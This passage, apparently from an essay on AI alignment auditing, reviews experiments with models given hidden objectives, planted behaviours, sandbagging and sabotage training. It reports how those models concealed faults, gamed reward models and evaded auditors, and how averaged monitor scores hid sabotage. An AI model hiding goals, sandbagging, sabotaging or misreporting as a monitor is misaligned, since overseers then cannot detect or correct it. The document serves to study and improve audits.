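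1. Put 50 general questions to the model and record its internal activity.
2. List the 50 most active features for each word or part of a word.
3. Discard the places where the features have no common theme, since these are probably noise.
4. Give the rest to an investigator, who decides what to ask the model next.

Nobody has to guess beforehand which features will be active. But people or models describe the features in words they already have, and the investigator must still work out why a feature matters. One model had learned to cheat on impossible programming problems by writing in the expected answers. The search turned up features about the format of programming competitions, a good clue, but the investigators asked general questions about puzzles and never found the cheating.

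### Four teams and one hidden objective

Measuring how many behaviours a method missed requires knowing what was there to find, which a list of its discoveries can't show. So in 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic gave a model a secret objective and asked four teams to look for it.

The model's objective was to get high scores from the kind of preference model that rates replies during training, even by exploiting its mistakes. The researchers invented 52 such mistakes, such as overrating recipes that contain chocolate, and taught the model about them through made-up documents. They also trained the model to keep its objective secret. The teams had three days to investigate the model, without knowing its objective or how the researchers had trained it.

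Three teams had the training data and the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. They found the objective by methods including searching the data, analyzing features and questioning the model in unusual ways. The fourth team, which could only exchange messages with the model, did not find the objective.

The successful teams found something nobody had told them to look for, which a fixed test could not have done. But the training data included documents about the mistakes the model was exploiting, so a team that searched the data well could come close to reading the answer. Outside testers often have only the access that the fourth team had. That team failed, but one team is too few to show whether limited access was the reason.

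People cannot repeat the exercise once they know the answer, so Anthropic tried AI investigators instead in *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (July 2025). A single investigator found the objective 13 per cent of the time. Investigators tended to stick to an early idea. When Anthropic ran many at once and had another agent combine their findings, the success rate rose to 42 per cent. Four independent attempts with a 13 per cent chance each would include at least one success about 43 per cent of the time. Running many investigators therefore helped less than it might have, either because they made the same mistakes or because the combining agent did not recognise a right answer.

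### Fifty-six models with planted behaviours

Sheshadri and colleagues ran a larger test. They planted 14 behaviours, such as flattery, a secret preference for Russia's interests and growing defensiveness about the dignity of inanimate objects. To plant each behaviour, they trained a model either on examples of it or on documents describing it. They also used two kinds of training, one per model, to stop the models from disclosing the behaviour, which made 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models.

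An AI investigator examined each model 16 times with each set of tools. It then made ten guesses and succeeded if any of them was right.

| What the investigator could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary conversation | 35.5% |
| Conversation and transcripts from Petri | 30.9% |
| Conversation and an adjustment to the model's internal activity meant to make it honest | 22.3% |
| Conversation and many text fragments, written by a helper model, for the model to continue | 58.0% |

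Extra evidence sometimes made the investigator worse. Models given the honesty adjustment often admitted to faults they did not have, and the investigator followed these false leads. With Petri, the investigator's successes rose from 17 to 41 out of 64 on models that give in to mistaken users, but fell from 60 to 37 on models that withhold information to protect animals. Petri's standard situations mostly give a model chances to commit serious sabotage, and the investigator asked fewer questions of its own when it read the transcripts.

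The models' training affected the investigators' success about as much as the choice of tool did. Across all the tools, investigators succeeded 51 per cent of the time with the easiest group of models, which had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confessing. They succeeded 22 per cent of the time with models that had learned from examples and had the stronger training. A developer who suspects that a model has a real hidden fault cannot know which group the model resembles.

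Allowing ten guesses is also generous, because nine can be wrong without penalty. In practice, a company that delayed a release over nine faults that did not exist would soon stop listening to its auditors.

### When false alarms count

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) did penalise false alarms. Sandbagging means hiding an ability during a test. One team trained two models to sandbag and three as decoys that performed normally but could have odd habits, such as switching languages or overusing double negatives. Another team then tried to tell the sandbagging models from the decoys.

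After 160 person-hours, the auditors had classified only one of the five models correctly. They mistook all three decoys for sandbaggers and missed one of the two actual sandbaggers. They then got 80 more hours and permission to train the models, and classified two correctly. Tossing a coin for each model would have produced an average of 2.5 correct classifications.

These auditors knew they were looking for sandbagging, so the result shows that having the right category is not enough. The decoys' habits looked suspicious, and the sandbaggers had learned to closely imitate a weaker model's answers. Training each sandbagger on a single correct answer restored its full ability, but the same training also improved some of the models that were not sandbagging, so it is better for removing sandbagging than for detecting it. One team and five models are too few to estimate how often auditors in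 general would fail.

A test in January 2026 went much better. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, trained three models to sabotage Anthropic's own work and compared them with two models without that training. An in-house version of Petri produced about 2,100 transcripts for each model. One researcher, who does the same job in the company's real audits, then had two hours to classify the models and got all five right.

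Without the researcher, the automated audit would have exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The judge model had nearly always detected sabotage in individual transcripts, but averaging the scores hid it. For example, if three transcripts out of 2,100 score 10 for sabotage instead of 1, the average rises by 27/2,100, or about 0.013, which nobody would notice. The researcher instead read the highest-scoring transcripts. One score that helped him was for bizarre behaviour, a category broad enough to cover things its designers had not imagined.

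Nobody had trained the saboteurs to hide, which made them easier to detect, and some wrote in their reasoning that they wanted to harm the company. The audit is therefore good evidence about careless saboteurs but very weak evidence about those that take care to hide.

### Seeing a behaviour and recognising it

An auditor has to come across a behaviour and also recognise that it matters. If a fraction $p$ of conversations contain it, and she recognises it each time with probability $r$, the chance that she finds it in $n$ conversations is

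$$1-(1-pr)^n$$

Suppose a behaviour occurs in 1 of 1,000 conversations and a reviewer reads 3,000. If she always recognises it, she has a 95 per cent chance of finding it. If she recognises it only one time in ten, the chance falls to about 26 per cent, and she would have to read about 30,000 conversations to raise it to 95 per cent again.

Even this may be too hopeful, because the formula treats every example as a new chance for her to recognise the behaviour. People often miss a behaviour because they have no concept of it, and then they miss it every time. Suppose instead that one reader in ten has the concept and always recognises the behaviour, while the other nine never do.

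| Who reads | Chance of finding the behaviour |
|---|---|
| One reader, 3,000 conversations | 9.5% |
| One reader, any number of conversations | At most 10% |
| Ten readers, 300 different conversations each | 23% |
| Ten readers, the same 3,000 conversations each | 62% |

The first and third rows involve the same amount of reading, but ten people are more than twice as likely as one to find the behaviour. They have this advantage only if they have different ideas. Ten copies of one AI model would probably perform much more like a single reader, which may partly explain why Anthropic's combined investigators did no better than 42 per cent.

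### Whether the limit has only moved

All of these methods still depend on a judgment about what is worth noticing. Petri's judge model scores a list of qualities, Clio's analyst chooses a question, and someone has to describe the features inside a model. A sceptic could say that the designers' ideas limit discovery as much as before, but at a later stage.

The sceptic is right that a judge is always needed, but a judge can change her categories after reading the material, unlike a fixed rule for counting refusals. Feest described psychologists revising their concept of memory in much the same way. The experiments with planted behaviours give some evidence of whether investigators actually revise their categories.

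The best example of measurement finding more than it was designed to find involves a model that Sheshadri and colleagues trained to give Anthropic researchers nothing but praise and to treat everyone else normally. Investigators who could only talk to the model rarely noticed the favouritism, since they had no reason to claim to work at Anthropic. Another tool made the model write the user's next message instead of its own. The model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic, which gave investigators the idea of comparing how it treated people from different AI companies. With this tool, they found the favouritism in 14 or 15 of 16 attempts, depending on how the researchers had planted it.

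Other investigators failed to revise their ideas despite the evidence. One planted behaviour made a model increasingly enthusiastic as a conversation went on. Petri's summaries described this directly, but investigators mistook it for sycophancy, a fault they already knew. About half of those who read the summaries also tested ideas taken from them, such as whether the model wanted to preserve itself, which investigators without the summaries almost never raised.

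So the limit on what evaluations can find has moved, sometimes a long way. A reader can notice a behaviour that a fixed score would not capture, but she may call it by the nearest familiar name. The favouritism was easier to catch because the invented users gave the investigator a simple comparison to make at once.

Another problem with using planted behaviours as evidence is that somebody had already thought of every one of them, even though the investigators didn't know what they were. Most are faults that AI researchers already worry about, such as flattery or secret loyalties, so an investigator who checks for the usual faults will find some of them without discovering anything new. Success rates with planted behaviours therefore probably overstate how well investigators would find behaviours nobody had thought of.

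Planting a behaviour may also make it easier to find. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that narrow training changes only a small part of a model, which may leave clearer traces than a fault that develops gradually. But they also trained their models not to confess, and many accidental faults would not be hidden in this way. It is hard to say which effect is larger.

The scoring can also ignore or even penalise real discoveries. The model that Sheshadri and colleagues started from had quirks of its own, which they did not remove. An investigator who noticed one of these would have got no credit, even though the purpose of an open-ended audit is to find things nobody planted. In the sabotage test, the researcher found that one of the supposedly innocent models had given a clearly false report while acting as a monitor. He treated it as a warning sign and still classified the model correctly.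 Had he taken it more seriously, he might have lost a point for a real discovery. The organisers of a blind test could fix this by checking every extra claim and giving credit for those they confirm.

### How far outside assessors trust the methods

These success rates affect how much a company should be reassured when it finds nothing. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) claims that "unknown severe pervasive misalignment is very unlikely" in its models. Pervasive misalignment here means harmful aims that a model has in most situations. The company bases this claim on its experience with earlier models, its experience with training processes designed to produce bad models, the way it trained these models, and its alignment assessment. Anthropic makes a weaker claim about harmful aims that appear only in special circumstances. It argues that their expected harm is low, but concedes that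 they may be harder to find and more harmful than it expects.

Suppose that before an audit somebody thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a model has a serious hidden fault. If an audit catches such faults with probability $d$ and never raises a false alarm, the chance of a fault after a clean audit is

$$\frac{0.1(1-d)}{0.1(1-d)+0.9}$$

An audit that catches 95 per cent of faults reduces the chance to about 0.6 per cent. At the 58 per cent success rate of the best tool in AuditBench, the chance falls only to 4.5 per cent. At the 22 per cent rate for the hardest models, it falls to 8 per cent, so the audit hardly changes it. The AuditBench rates come from one AI investigator and 14 planted behaviours, and Anthropic's own audits could be much more or less likely to catch a real fault.

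METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's argument in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed as a best guess that the risk of catastrophe was low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause one, rather than because of the company's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. They also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, based on examples that the company showed them but withheld from the public version.

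Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight. They based it only on Anthropic's internal version of the report and did not audit the models themselves. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review. It made no redactions, and the reviewers say they changed none of their conclusions.

If models are judged low-risk because their abilities are limited, that judgement becomes less reassuring as they improve, even if nobody finds anything new. The case for low risk would then have to rely more on better methods of detection. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), the researcher Ajeya Cotra writes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. She adds that good scores on alignment benchmarks are hard to interpret, because a company's training may have taught its models to game them. An auditor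 who works without a fixed list of questions is harder to game, but only until the company starts training its models on the auditor's findings.
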